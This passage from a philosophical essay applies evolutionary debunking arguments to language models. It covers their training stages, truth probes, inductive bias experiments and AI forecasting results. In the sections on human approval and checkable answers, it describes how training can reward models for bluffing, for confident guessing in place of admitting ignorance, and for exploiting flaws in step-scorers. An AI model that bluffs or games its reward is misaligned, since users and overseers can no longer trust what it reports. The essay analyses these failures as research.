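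Park also objects to philosophers who use evolution to show that our faculties are reliable. He says they argue in a circle, although he considers this less serious than self-defeat. He recommends that philosophers not appeal to the theory of evolution at all when it is itself in question. That seems too strict. If some circular tests can give unfavourable results, as Lipton argued, someone who already accepts the theory may learn something by using it to examine her own reasoning.

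The table compares the targets by whether the case for evolution depends on them.

| Target | Does the case for evolution depend on it? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| All our faculties | Yes | Self-defeating if asserted; at best it exposes a conflict in an opponent's beliefs |
| All induction | Yes, for example in estimating how often traits appear | Self-defeating in the same way |
| All abduction | Common ancestry may not, but the history of the human mind does | The debunker loses her own account of where the method came from |
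| Low initial probability for hypotheses adjusted to fit the data | Yes | Self-defeating, and everyday learning needs it too |
| Simplicity, as a way to choose between theories that agree about everything observable | Mostly not | Evolution survives; the argument still needs a disputed account of the preference's origin |
| The belief that facts generally have explanations | Common ancestry does not; de Ray's own principle appeals to explanation | Works at most against realists, who can reject his other premises |
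| Expecting streaks, or purposes in nature | No | Evolution survives, but experiments and biology show the errors without it, and realists lose nothing |
| Armchair metaphysics | No | Evolution survives, and so does nearly all of science |

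## Training compared with natural selection

People also rely on generalisations that machines make. A gardener might ask a *language model*, a program that produces text, whether tonight's weather will kill her tomatoes. The program contains a vast number of adjustable quantities, its parameters, and *training* means adjusting them so that the program scores better on a chosen measure. It generalises as it does because those habits scored well, much as people have theirs because their ancestors left descendants. For a trained system, the debunking schema becomes:

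1. The system generalises as it does because training kept whatever scored well.
2. Scoring well did not depend on whether its generalisations were right.
3. Anyone who learns this loses her support for relying on them.

The argument no longer risks defeating itself, because the gardener is not the program she is judging. She can accept the conclusion and stop trusting the program while keeping the reasoning by which she found out about its training, unless she learned about it from the program. The history is also easier to establish, because developers choose the measure themselves. The argument therefore depends mostly on the second step, which must be assessed separately for each measure. Language models are usually trained on several: predicting the next word, winning human approval, and giving answers that pass a check.

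### Predicting the next word

In the first stage, the model receives a stretch of human text and gives a probability to each *token* (a word or part of a word) that might come next. Its penalty is the *log loss*, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. The penalty is close to zero if that probability was near one, and large if it was near zero.

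Suppose that the phrase "when the moon is full, frost is" appears in many of the training texts. In 70 per cent of them the next word is "more", as in "more likely", and in the other 30 per cent it is "no", as in "no more likely". If the model gives "more" a probability of q and "no" the remainder, its average penalty is:

−0.7 ln q − 0.3 ln(1 − q)

The average penalty is 0.61 when q, the probability the model gives to "more", is 0.7, and 0.76 when q is 0.9. The penalty is lowest when q is exactly 0.7, so training favours a probability that matches how often the assertion appears in the training text, rather than the probability that it is true. A full moon does not bring frost, yet a model that gave "more" a probability of only 0.1 would have an average penalty of 1.64.

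In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) point out that models copy errors from their training text, and argue that this stage of training would produce errors even if every sentence in the text were true. They asked a leading model three times for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew, and it gave three different wrong dates. If a person's birthday appears nowhere in the text, a model can do no better than give each of the 365 dates about the same probability. Those probabilities are sensible, but if the model then picks a date and prints it, the result will be false 364 times out of 365.

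Kalai and colleagues calculate how common such errors should be. If a fifth of the birthdays in the text appear exactly once, a model at this stage should get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong. This is because the number of facts that appear only once is a guide to how many don't appear at all. A model could avoid these errors by always printing "I don't know", but it would then be very bad at predicting text.

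The gardener who treats the program's output as advice is using something made for one job to do another, a little like Koon's Pete, who used a discarded metronome as a detector. But in her case the two jobs are related. People often write what is true, so a program that predicts their writing will often print what is true.

### Whether good prediction requires truth

Some critics say that a program that only models word sequences cannot be sensitive to truth at all. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) reply that tracking the truth may be a good way to predict words. Similarly, an investor who cares only about profit still needs beliefs about companies to make money. They also cite Quine's remark that creatures that are always wrong in their inductions tend to die before reproducing, and suggest that the pressure to predict well could favour accuracy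 in a similar way.

The comparison with the investor works for some texts but not others. A model that predicts the next line in a table of temperatures, or the answer to a sum in a textbook, will do better if it gets the temperature or the sum right. The investor loses money when she is wrong about a company, but when a book of folklore repeats a false belief about the moon, a model does worse if it predicts anything else. A very good predictor might need to represent both what is true about frost, to predict what a meteorologist would write, and what most people say about it. It could then output the falsehood even though its parameters also encoded the truth.

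Levinstein and Herrmann don't claim that training must produce accurate beliefs. They mention models of evolution in which creatures do better by misperceiving what they stand to gain, and others in which learning from the environment gives no net advantage. They conclude that whether language models have beliefs is "largely an empirical matter".

In *Deflating Deflationism* (2025), Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues examine arguments that use a model's training to debunk its apparent mental capacities. For instance, someone might say that a model that solves a logic puzzle isn't really reasoning, because its developers only trained it to predict the next word. Grzankowski and colleagues hold that such an argument works only if the explanation from training competes with the explanation from reasoning, so that anyone who accepts one has to reject the other, and is also the better explanation.

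They think the argument usually fails the first test. "Predicting the next word" covers many different tasks. Completing "All men are mortal, Socrates is a man, therefore Socrates is" is a logic task as well as a prediction task, and a model can get good at completing such sentences by learning some logic. The debunker's argument may also fail Kahane's test for an off-track process, since learning logic is a way of tracking the truth.

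Debunkers who pass the first test usually appeal to parsimony, since their explanation doesn't postulate any reasoning. Grzankowski and colleagues answer that the simpler explanation is nearly empty. Whatever a model prints, one can say afterwards that training to predict words produced it, but this doesn't tell us which puzzles the model will solve tomorrow. (A debunker who shares Graber and Golemon's doubts about simplicity could hardly rely on parsimony here anyway.)

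Some debunkers claim that a model's history rules out a capacity. For example, they might say that nothing can understand language unless it learned by working out what other speakers meant. Grzankowski and colleagues reply that such a debunker has to show both that the capacity requires a particular history and that the model lacks that history. They add that cognitive science is rarely advanced enough to settle whether the history is required. They do accept that training on human descriptions of experience plausibly explains why models produce reports of conscious experience, and that this explanation competes with the explanation that the models are conscious.

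These replies show that "it can't reason" doesn't follow from "it only predicts words". They leave open whether any model does reason, because a model might complete the sentence about Socrates from memory. Telling whether a particular model reasons requires finding out what it learned.

Levinstein and Herrmann tested one way of doing this with *probes*, small programs that read a model's internal activity while it processes a sentence and learn to classify the sentence as true or false. Probes trained on statements about other subjects correctly classified 81 to 83 per cent of statements about science. When Levinstein and Herrmann negated the statements, as in "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", the figure fell to 37 to 41 per cent, which is worse than guessing. The probes had probably learned to detect something that only correlated with truth in the original examples. In principle, a probe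 might even detect whether most people believe a statement instead of whether it is true, which is the confusion one would expect from the example of the moon.

That experiment is evidence against the probes more than against the model, and later results are better. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposed conditions that an internal state must meet to count as belief-like. *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads* (2026) applied four of them and found that large models' internal states were strongly sensitive to truth and that altering those states reliably changed the models' behavior. The states were only moderately coherent across related statements. These results are good evidence that learning to predict text can produce some sensitivity to truth. But to distinguish sensitivity to truth from sensitivity to popular opinion, researchers need many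 test statements that most people get wrong.

### Winning human approval

After the first stage, developers usually train the model further by *reinforcement learning*. The model produces whole answers, each answer receives a score, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. In one version, people compare answers and say which they prefer. Developers train a second program, the *reward model*, to predict these preferences, and it then scores the language model's answers.

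When people rate a model's answers, its score depends on correctness only to the extent that they can detect mistakes. Suppose they approve every correct answer, every mistake they miss, and 60 per cent of answers that admit uncertainty. The model could instead give a confident answer with a 50 per cent chance of being right. If people notice 90 per cent of mistakes, they will approve the confident answer 55 per cent of the time (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1), so admitting uncertainty scores better. If they notice only 30 per cent, they will approve it 85 per cent of the time (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.7), so bluffing scores better. Training therefore encourages bluffing most where people are worst at checking. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) also warns that this kind of training can reward confidence whether or not the answer is correct.

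Further training can also correct errors. Kalai and colleagues report that it reduces some of the mistakes that models copy from text, such as common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. If the people who compare the answers know that the moon doesn't bring frost, the model may stop producing the claim that it does, however often that claim appears in its training text.

The measure does favour accuracy about people. Because the reward model estimates human preferences, Grzankowski and colleagues think it particularly plausible that language models learn to represent human psychology at this stage. But skill at understanding people is no reason to trust judgements about particles, as Graber and Golemon argued about our ancestors.

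### Answers that a program can check

In some subjects, developers can replace human approval with an automatic check. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists mathematics, computer code, formal proofs, games, and factual questions with answers in a database. The model attempts a problem many times, a program checks the final result of each attempt, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to such training, describes this as checking the result without checking the steps that led to it.

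The second step of the debunking argument looks false here, because an answer scores well only if it is right, or at least passes the check. The check may be faulty. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), comparing a final answer with a known value is simple but brittle, because a model may solve the problem but write the answer in a form that the checker doesn't recognise. Incorrect code can also pass every test if the tests miss its mistakes. Apart from these faults, the score depends on whether the answer is true, whereas next-word prediction and approval depend on truth only through what people write and notice.

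Ignoring the path to an answer is more of a problem, because training then rewards bad reasoning whenever it leads to a good answer. A pupil who reduces 16/64 by crossing out both sixes gets 1/4, which is correct, and earns the same reward as one who divides both numbers by 16. Over many fractions the bad method earns less, since crossing out the twos in 12/24 gives 1/4 when the answer is 1/2. Fales's argument about false premises applies again, because a wrong general procedure will eventually reduce the reward if the problems are varied enough.

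Variety does not help with steps that make no difference to the answer. If a model's written reasoning contains an irrelevant or invalid step that the answer doesn't depend on, a reward based on checking the answer won't penalise that step. As *VeriGate* (2026) explains, such rewards typically depend only on the final answer and give no direct information about which steps helped. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) makes the same criticism, and one of its tests asks a second model to predict the answer from the question and the written reasoning. If the second model couldn't do this, the reasoning would be a poor guide to why anyone should accept the answer.

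Developers are also trying to reward the reasoning that leads to an answer. *VeriLogic* (2026) gives separate rewards for lines of logical argument with proofs that a program has checked, so the reward no longer depends only on whether the final answer is correct. However, its checks do not cover every step that the model writes in ordinary language. Developers can also train a second model to score each step, but *VeriGate* notes that such scorers can be biased and that the model in training may learn to exploit their mistakes.

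A debunker of these models should therefore target their written reasoning more than their answers. She also has a good argument about subjects that no program can check. When two theories make the same predictions, no test can show which one is true, so this kind of training cannot have favoured the right choice between them. As with Talbott's good learners, a general skill might carry over to these subjects, but nothing would have corrected the model's mistakes in them.

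Even a perfectly accurate check can encourage false statements if it gives no credit for admitting ignorance. Suppose that a right answer scores 1, and a wrong answer and "I don't know" both score 0. A guess with a 10 per cent chance of being right scores 0.1 on average, so guessing is better than abstaining. If a wrong answer loses 1 point instead, the same guess scores 0.1 × 1 − 0.9 × 1 = −0.8 on average, so abstaining is better. Kalai and colleagues make this argument mainly about the public tests that developers use to compare their models. They found that nine of ten popular tests graded answers only as right or wrong, with no credit for "I don't know".

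"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes that a test should state how confident a model must be before it answers. If the threshold is t, a right answer should earn 1 point, abstaining should earn 0, and a wrong answer should lose t/(1 − t) points. For t = 0.9, the penalty is 9 points. A model that is 80 per cent sure would then score 0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1 on average by answering, and one that is 95 per cent sure would score 0.95 − 0.05 × 9 = 0.5. In general, answering scores better on average than abstaining exactly when the chance of being right is greater than t.

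A model's tendency to guess doesn't prove that its underlying estimates are wrong, just as a bird's tendency to flee at every rustle doesn't prove that it misjudges the danger. But further training can also make the estimates worse. Kalai and colleagues reproduce a comparison of GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, before and after reinforcement learning. On multiple-choice questions, the probabilities it gave its answers closely matched how often they were correct before this training, but matched less well afterwards.

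### Where the comparison with selection breaks down

Selection and training work by different mechanisms. Selection can only act on variants that already exist, and it works through their bearers' offspring. In training, a program calculates for each parameter whether a small increase or decrease would improve the score, then changes all the parameters slightly in the better direction. This list of directions is the *gradient*. Buckman points out in *Gradient Descent Is Not Learning, But Evolution* that under certain assumptions evolution also moves traits along a gradient, so the two processes are less different than they seem. He adds that calculating the gradient directly is vastly more efficient.

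This efficiency does not favour either side in a debunking argument. A habit that lowers the score is less likely to survive by luck in a trained system than in a small population of animals, which is reassuring if the score rewards truth. But if the score rewards something else, efficient training will fit the system more closely to that, as with the model that has the folklore about the moon.

A bigger difference is that evolution built a learner, whereas training also supplies much of what is learned. The gardener inherited a tendency to generalise, but she learned that frost kills tomatoes by seeing hers die. A language model acquires both its habits and most of its information in training, and both are stored in the same parameters. Its training is therefore like human evolution and education combined. Even if someone shows that its habits had little to do with truth, it may still have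 learned its particular claims about frost from reliable texts.

A model's closest counterpart to Quine's inborn sense of similarity is its *inductive bias*, meaning whatever makes it prefer one generalisation over others that fit the data equally well. The training measure can't explain this preference by itself. No existing text reports on an emerald first examined after 1 January 2030, so a model that generalised in terms of "grue" could score as well as one that generalised in terms of "green". If models favour "green", it must be because of how developers built and trained them, or because the people who wrote the texts use that word.

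Finally, developers can change the measure used to train a model, whereas people can only learn to compensate for any bad habits they have from natural selection. For example, if right-or-wrong grading makes a model guess, its developers can add a penalty for wrong answers and retrain it. A successful debunking argument about a model is therefore often a reason to repair it, though developers can reward truth only where they have some way of recognising it.

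### Inherited human habits

Language models learn from human writing, so they may inherit human habits of inference. Suppose Graber and Golemon are right that physicists prefer simple theories for reasons unconnected with the truth about particles. Physics papers will then reflect that preference, and a model that predicts those papers well will reproduce it, even though training would not have tested whether the preference leads to true theories.

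Shared habits don't always have this explanation. When researchers ask people how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, many answer "two", without noticing that it was Noah's ark. Grzankowski and colleagues report that early or smaller language models often made the same mistake. The models might have copied it from people, or they might have made it independently, because in both people and models a familiar pattern of words leads too quickly to a familiar answer.

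A model's agreement with a human judgement supports that judgement less if the model partly copies human opinions. Suppose that a claim in physics is as likely to be true as false, and that a physicist who is right about such claims 80 per cent of the time accepts it. The odds in its favour are now 4 to 1. If an equally reliable physicist who has worked independently also accepts it, the odds rise to 16 to 1. Suppose instead that the second opinion comes from a program that repeats the first physicist's opinion three times out of four, and otherwise judges independently with the same reliability. The program will agree with the physicist 95 per cent of the time if the claim is true (0.75 + 0.25 × 0.8), and 80 per cent of the time if it is false (0.75 + 0.25 × 0.2). Its agreement therefore raises the odds only to 4.75 to 1.

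Scientific realists can't defend simplicity by pointing out that language models also favor simple theories, because physicists and models may share the same mistakes. Training on checkable answers makes a model more independent of us, since a proof checker's verdict doesn't depend on what mathematicians expected. But the added independence is limited to subjects where answers can be checked, which excludes the choice between theories that make the same predictions.

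### Whether evolution is any guide to training

In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023), Quintin Pope argues against drawing lessons about AI from human evolution. He is responding to people who expect AI systems to become more capable very suddenly, because human abilities grew rapidly in a short period of evolutionary time. Pope thinks this growth had a special cause, which was that culture allowed people to pass on some of what they had learned. Brains learn much faster than species evolve, but before culture, nearly everything each generation learned was lost when it died.

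Pope estimates that a brain updating twice a second makes about 1.2 billion updates in a 20-year generation, while evolution takes a single step. Even if people passed on only one ten-thousandth of what they learn, culture would advance about 100,000 times as fast as biological evolution. Developers do not train AI systems by running billions of learning steps and then deleting the learner, so he sees no similar speedup available to AI.

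He also denies that modern people are like a system trained in one environment and then used in another. People learn throughout their lives, so he regards ancestral and modern humans as different "training runs" of the same kind of system. This is a useful objection to debunkers of science, who tend to write as if selection had trained people to deal with predators and physicists then applied that training to particles. A physicist's brain has spent years learning from physics. But the objection doesn't help with an innate preference, because it would be present in every run, and a physicist's training would correct it only if it led to noticeable mistakes.

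Pope concludes that if we understand why human abilities grew so rapidly, and that cause is absent from AI development, there is no reason to mention evolution when forecasting how fast AI will develop. He compares evolution to a car company run by "insane space clowns" who used landmines as hubcaps, and argues that other manufacturers have nothing to learn from its cars exploding.

That is a fair reply to a forecast based only on the human explosion, but it doesn't rule out every comparison between selection and training. Both keep what scores well, and neither reliably removes an error that doesn't affect the score. Evolution left such errors in folk physics, for example. Selection didn't produce minds that were accurate even where accuracy made no difference to survival, and this is weak evidence that training won't do the equivalent. If selection had, we would have some reason to hope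 for the same from training.

The evidence is weak because training and natural selection differ so much, but a debunker of language models hardly needs it. The calculation about the moon and frost shows, without relying on biology, that a model can score best by repeating a falsehood. Pope is therefore right to advise looking at the mechanism, which supports the debunker's argument about folklore but counts against her argument about arithmetic.

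## What experiments show about how trained systems generalise

How a trained system treats new cases depends on its inductive bias as well as on what training rewards. Researchers have begun to measure that bias, and they can also test trained systems on cases not used in training. These experiments matter to the debunking argument because they provide evidence about a method's reliability that doesn't come from its history.

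### Three berries

According to the no-free-lunch theorem, no way of learning does better than another on average across all possible rules. For example, suppose a forager knows of red, blue and black berries, and each kind is either edible or poisonous. There are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible rules about which are which. She eats a red berry and a blue one and feels fine, which eliminates six of the rules. Black berries are edible under one of the remaining two rules and poisonous under the other, so whatever she guesses about them will be right under only one. The same would be true if the red and blue berries had turned out differently, so every way of guessing, including a counterinductivist's, is right about the black berries under exactly four of the eight rules.

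Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, credit David Wolpert and Cullen Schaffer with the general result that every learner, averaged over all problems with two possible answers, is 50 per cent accurate on examples it hasn't seen. Another version of the theorem, which involves no averaging, states that for every learner there is some problem on which it will probably do badly but a different learner would get everything right.

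The apparent proof that Hume was right depends on counting every rule equally. That is a strong assumption, because it means that the red and blue berries carry no information about the black ones. Suppose instead that the three kinds are all edible with probability 0.4 and all poisonous with probability 0.4, and that the other six rules share the remaining 0.2 equally. Once the forager has found that the red and blue berries are edible, the probability that the black ones are too is 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.2/6), or about 0.92. Induction is now an excellent policy, and counterinduction is a dangerous one. A learner therefore needs an inductive bias that suits the world it is in, but the theorem does not establish whether our bias suits our world.

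### Data that a short program could print

Goldblum and colleagues accept the theorem but deny that its average is very relevant to real problems. They measure how patterned data is by its *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest program in a fixed programming language that prints the data. A million alternating zeros and ones have a low complexity, because a very short program can print them. Most strings have no such program, and at most about one in 500,000 has a program that is 20 or more binary digits shorter than the string itself. An average over all possible sets of data is therefore almost entirely an average over data with no pattern to learn.

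To show that real data are different, Goldblum and colleagues used trained networks to compress the answers to real problems. Suppose that each of 10,000 photographs shows either a cat or a dog. Listing the answers takes 10,000 binary digits. A network that gives each correct answer a probability of 0.9 reduces this to about 0.15 digits per answer (−log₂ 0.9), or roughly 1,520 in total. If describing the network takes fewer than the 8,480 digits saved, the answers contain a pattern. Goldblum and colleagues made large savings of this kind, which random answers would almost never allow, on most of the data tables they tried and on two standard photograph collections.

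This is good evidence that the theorem is irrelevant to most of the problems people give machines. It is weaker evidence about the world in general, since people rarely collect and label data unless they expect to find a pattern. It also doesn't solve Hume's problem of induction, because all the data come from the past. The length of a description depends on the language it is written in, so "grue" remains a problem.

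Goldblum and colleagues also found that neural networks are biased towards data with low complexity. They turned tables of data about airline delays and advertising clicks into small images, and trained image-recognition networks to make predictions from them. The networks predicted well even though the arrangement of the pixels was meaningless. In another experiment, they gave GPT-3, an OpenAI language model from 2020, sequences of numbers such as 0, 3, 8, 15, which comes from the formula (2 + i) × i. The probability GPT-3 assigned to a sequence fell exponentially with the length of the shortest formula for it.

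Goldblum and colleagues found that copies of GPT-2, an earlier model than GPT-3, produced repetitive strings far more often than expected by chance, even when their parameters were still random. Training on text strengthened this preference for simple patterns. GPT-3 might have acquired its similar preference from human writing, but a language model that shares a physicist's preference for simple patterns need not have copied it from the physicist.

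People chose this type of network from many alternatives because it predicted well on many kinds of data. The preference's reliability therefore helps to explain why people use networks that have it, just as a thermometer's accuracy helps to explain why shops sell it. A debunker might overlook this selection and welcome the result, reasoning that a preference that exists before training can't be a response to any truth about the world.

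### Weakening the preference

Networks might prefer simple answers but predict well for some other reason. To test this, Mingard, Rees and colleagues varied the strength of the preference in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2025). Earlier researchers had usually been unable to do this.

Mingard and colleagues worked with networks that take seven yes-or-no inputs and give a yes-or-no answer. There are 2⁷ = 128 combinations of inputs. A *Boolean function* assigns an answer to each combination, so there are 2¹²⁸ such functions, or about 3 × 10³⁸. The researchers picked a target function, trained a network on 64 of the combinations until it got them all right, and then tested it on the other 64. About 2 × 10¹⁹ functions fit the training answers perfectly and differ only on the test combinations. This is the berry problem on a much larger scale, and a learner that picks one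 of these functions at random gets about half the test answers right.

To measure a function's complexity, they wrote its 128 answers as a string of zeros and ones and applied a Lempel–Ziv measure, which looks for repetition, as the software that makes zip files does. It roughly counts the new patterns that appear along the string. To find out which functions a network tends to compute before training, they set its parameters at random 100 million times and recorded which function it computed each time. Simple functions came up exponentially more often than complex ones.

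In one type of network, drawing the random parameters from a wider range weakened this preference. When the target was simple, the weakly biased networks made considerably more mistakes on the test than the strongly biased ones. When the target was very complex, both did badly. Both kinds of network got every training example right, so what training rewarded can't explain the difference in their test results.

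Mingard and colleagues estimate that even the weakly biased networks produced the simplest functions about 10²⁵ times as often as an average function. This bias was still too weak to offset the much larger number of complex functions. The number of functions roughly doubles with each additional unit of complexity. If the probability of producing any particular function halves at the same time, the two effects cancel, and a network is about as likely to produce a simple function as a complex one. But if the bias is weaker, so that the probability halves only with every *two* units, the network is 2⁴⁰ times (about a trillion times) as likely to produce some function of complexity 100 as some function of complexity 20.

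Mingard and colleagues found the same pattern with photographs and handwritten digits. The networks with the stronger preference for simplicity made fewer mistakes, and their advantage shrank when the researchers made the target more complex by giving a quarter or half of the digits wrong labels. The researchers suggest that the success of neural networks on so many scientific problems reflects something deep about the structure of nature.

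These results count against the idea that a preference for simplicity works only in the field where it first proved useful, as Graber and Golemon suspected of the human preference. The same general bias helps with digits, photographs, airline delays and invented functions. But the experiments test only whether it helps predict answers that somebody can look up. They also concern the simplicity of what a network computes, and a network can compute something simple without being good at proposing simple explanations in words.

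### Too narrow and too broad

*Language Models Do Not Follow Occam's Razor* (Sun and Saparov, 2025) tests how well language models propose explanations. Each puzzle describes part of an invented world and lists facts to be explained. In one example, Amy, Pamela and Jerry are all "dalpists", and all three are rainy. The model should propose that dalpists are rainy, which is an induction. In another, dalpists are liquid, rainy and brown, and so is Jerry. The model should propose that Jerry is a dalpist, which is an abduction. Because the words are invented, it is unlikely that the answer appeared in a model's training text.

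Sun and Saparov built each world as a tree of categories and hid some of its rules. They gave the models three scores. *Weak accuracy* is the share of puzzles in which the model's hypotheses explain all the facts, and *strong accuracy* is the share in which they exactly match the hidden rules. The third score, *quality*, compares how much work the hypotheses do:

quality = (average number of uses per proposed hypothesis) / (average number of uses per hidden rule)

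Each explanation in which a hypothesis appears counts as one use, and the quality score is zero if the proposed hypotheses leave any fact unexplained. Suppose there are three hidden rules with three uses each, and one of them is that all rodents are mammals. A model finds the other two, but in place of the rodent rule it proposes that rats are mammals and that squirrels are mammals, and it adds an unnecessary hypothesis about cats. Its five hypotheses have 3, 3, 2, 1 and 1 uses. That is an average of 2, compared with 3 for the hidden rules, so its quality score is 2/3.

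Sun and Saparov tested five models released in 2024 and early 2025. When there was one hidden rule and one level of categories, all five scored above 80 per cent on every type of puzzle. When there were several hidden rules, adding a second level of categories lowered every model except GPT-4o from above 80 per cent to below 50. With four levels, every model still explained all the facts in at least 20 per cent of the puzzles, but strong accuracy and quality were extremely low. Some models reversed a rule, turning "all cats are mammals" into "all mammals are cats". Others proposed a general rule and then needlessly repeated it for a smaller category, or offered an observed fact as its own explanation. Worked examples of equal difficulty helped with the harder puzzles. Training that rewards answers checked to be correct brought only a moderate improvement.

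Newer models have replaced the ones these figures describe, and Sun and Saparov have since changed their title to a question, *Do Language Models Follow Occam's Razor?* They also assume in their scoring that simpler is better, even though a model with separate hypotheses about rats and squirrels has explained everything it was asked to explain. The more general rule is true in the puzzles only because Sun and Saparov made it so. They checked the quality score against the judgement of three people with graduate degrees in science or technology. In 79 of 100 puzzles, the hypothesis that most of the three preferred also had the highest quality score. This shows that the score captures human taste in explanations, but a debunker of simplicity thinks that this taste itself needs a defence.

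Models can also generalise too broadly. In *Weird Generalization* (2025), Betley and colleagues trained a model to give outdated names for bird species. It then began to answer unrelated questions as if it were living in the nineteenth century. The training examples fitted both a narrow hypothesis, "use old names for birds", and a broad one, "answer like someone from the past", and the model's behaviour fitted the broad one. Neither hypothesis is obviously simpler. The narrow one covers less, but the broad one may be easier for a model already trained on a lot of nineteenth-century prose. Knowing that networks prefer simplicity is therefore not enough to predict what a particular model will do, so developers have to test it with questions outside the subject on which they trained it.

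### Predictions from the training task

Knowing what a model was trained to do can help researchers choose which questions to ask. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, argue that we should understand language models through the problem they were trained to solve. They borrow this approach from biology. Clark's nutcrackers store thousands of seeds a year and have to find them again, while scrub jays rely much less on stored seeds. One would therefore expect nutcrackers to have better spatial memories than scrub jays, and experiments have shown that they do.

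McCoy and colleagues reasoned that a system trained to predict the next word should do better when the correct answer is probable text, even in tasks where probability is irrelevant. They tested this on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. In one task, the models had to decode a message by moving each letter a fixed number of places back in the alphabet. GPT-4 succeeded 51 per cent of the time when the message was a probable sentence and 13 per cent when it was an improbable one. When the task was to reverse a list of words, its success rates were 97 and 53 per cent.

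The models also did better on common tasks than on equally difficult rare ones. Shifting each letter 13 places in the alphabet to encode a message is over 100 times more common on the internet than shifting it 12 places. GPT-4 correctly decoded "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" when the shift was 13, but when the shift was 12, it decoded the same message as "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet". It also correctly multiplied 328 by 9/5 and added 32, the formula for converting Celsius to Fahrenheit, but got the wrong answer when asked to multiply by 7/5 and add 31.

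This is the most useful kind of argument from origins. McCoy and colleagues used the models' history to identify where they might fail, and tests showed that the models did fail there. If GPT-4 had decoded improbable messages as well as probable ones, its history would have been no reason to distrust it on that task. They studied only the next-word prediction stage of training, and said that a complete analysis should include later stages.

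Developers now use checkable answers to train models to reason at length before they reply. In 2024, the same researchers tested o1, an early OpenAI model trained this way. It did much better than its predecessors, especially on rare versions of common tasks, but it was still more accurate when the text was probable. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) notes that models can now count the letter r in "strawberry", once a famous failure, and solve important open problems in mathematics. The percentages for GPT-4 therefore show what one kind of training produced in 2023, and would be a poor guide to a model trained in 2026.

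### When a record replaces a history

A gardener who wants to know whether to trust a program about frost doesn't have to settle the argument about its training. She can check its forecasts against a thermometer. Suppose she has heard about all the folklore in its training text, and thinks there is only one chance in ten that it is any good. If it is good, it is right on 80 per cent of nights. Otherwise it does no better than a coin toss. After 20 nights it has been right 16 times. The ratio between the probabilities of this result on the two hypotheses is:

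(0.8¹⁶ × 0.2⁴) / 0.5²⁰ ≈ 47

Her odds that the program is good were 1 to 9, and they are now about 5 to 1. If the next 20 nights go equally well, the odds will be about 250 to 1. Her doubts about the program's origins, which mattered a lot at first, now make almost no difference. She uses her own induction, not the program's, to infer that its record will continue on future nights.

Developers do something similar with a *held-out test*, made up of examples that they keep out of training. One worry is that if they test many models and choose the one with the best result, it may only have been lucky. Goldblum and colleagues point out that this danger is smaller than people tend to think. If there are N models and n test examples, then with probability 1 − δ no model's true error rate will exceed its error rate on the test by more than:

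√[(ln N + ln(1/δ)) / 2n]

For 100 million models, 20,000 examples and δ = 0.01, this comes to about 0.024, or 2.4 percentage points. Goldblum and colleagues give a looser limit of 3.4 percentage points. The number of models has little effect because only its logarithm appears in the formula.

The formula assumes that the system will meet cases like those in the test. A network trained to recognise cows from photographs taken in fields may instead learn to detect grass. It will then do well on more photographs of fields but fail on a photograph of a cow on a beach. *A too-good-to-be-true prior to reduce shortcut reliance* warns that simple solutions to hard problems are especially likely to be shortcuts of this kind, and that they can pass held-out tests. Evolution took millions of years to produce good eyesight, so if a very simple program appears to match it, we should suspect a shortcut.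 This qualifies Mingard and colleagues' results, because their test cases came from the same 128 combinations as the training cases. A preference for simplicity may help a system on familiar kinds of data but hurt it when conditions change.

Testing language models raises a further difficulty, because the answers may be in their training data. Questions about the future avoid this problem because nobody yet knows the answers. The forecasting platform Metaculus (2026) made this point when it launched FutureEval, which compares forecasts by AI systems and people. In February 2026, its professional forecasters were still ahead of the AI systems, but Metaculus projected that the systems could overtake them by the middle of 2027.

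On 5 September 2026, an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time. The Cup had hundreds of entrants, and its questions included whether an American state or EU country would restrict the building of data centres. AIs also took second and fifth place, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future* also reports that AIs took the top two places. In July, an analysis by the Forecasting Research Institute had suggested that AI systems performed as well as *superforecasters*, the best human forecasters, on the institute's own changing set of questions.

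One tournament is limited evidence, because the winner among hundreds of entrants probably had some luck. Telling the Future, whose author works with an AI forecasting company, describes such results as closer to exhibitions than to strict head-to-head contests. The institute's analysis is better evidence, although it showed only that any difference between AI agents and skilled human forecasters was too small to detect. The evidence is still enough to refute a debunker who says that a program trained to predict words must be unreliable about events. The Hindustan Times article points out that these forecasters use general language models with no special training on data about the questions. Whatever habits the models learned in training carried over to politics and business, where people could check the results.

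Track records also make the evolutionary argument less important for human judgement. Hindustan Times describes a 2015 study in which Barbara Mellers and her colleagues found that superforecasters predicted events 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters predicted them 60 days ahead. Both groups have the same evolutionary history, so we can use people's past forecasts, but not that history, to decide which of two people to believe about next year's election.

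### Questions without a record

A method's track record supports it only for questions like those in the record. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* distinguishes ordinary forecasts from conditional ones, such as how the chance of a stock-market crash would change *if* a certain party won an election. About a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute had found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Experts there thought the systems were still behind the best superforecasters. They expect gradual improvement and are working on a better test.

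The gardener faces the same difficulty on a small scale. She can find out in the morning whether there was frost overnight. It is harder to find out whether covering her tomatoes will save them, because if she covers them and they survive, she doesn't know whether they would have survived uncovered. She can test this by covering half the plants. A country can't hold the same election twice with different winners, so the only evidence about this kind of forecast comes from other elections, or from other subjects where experiments are possible.

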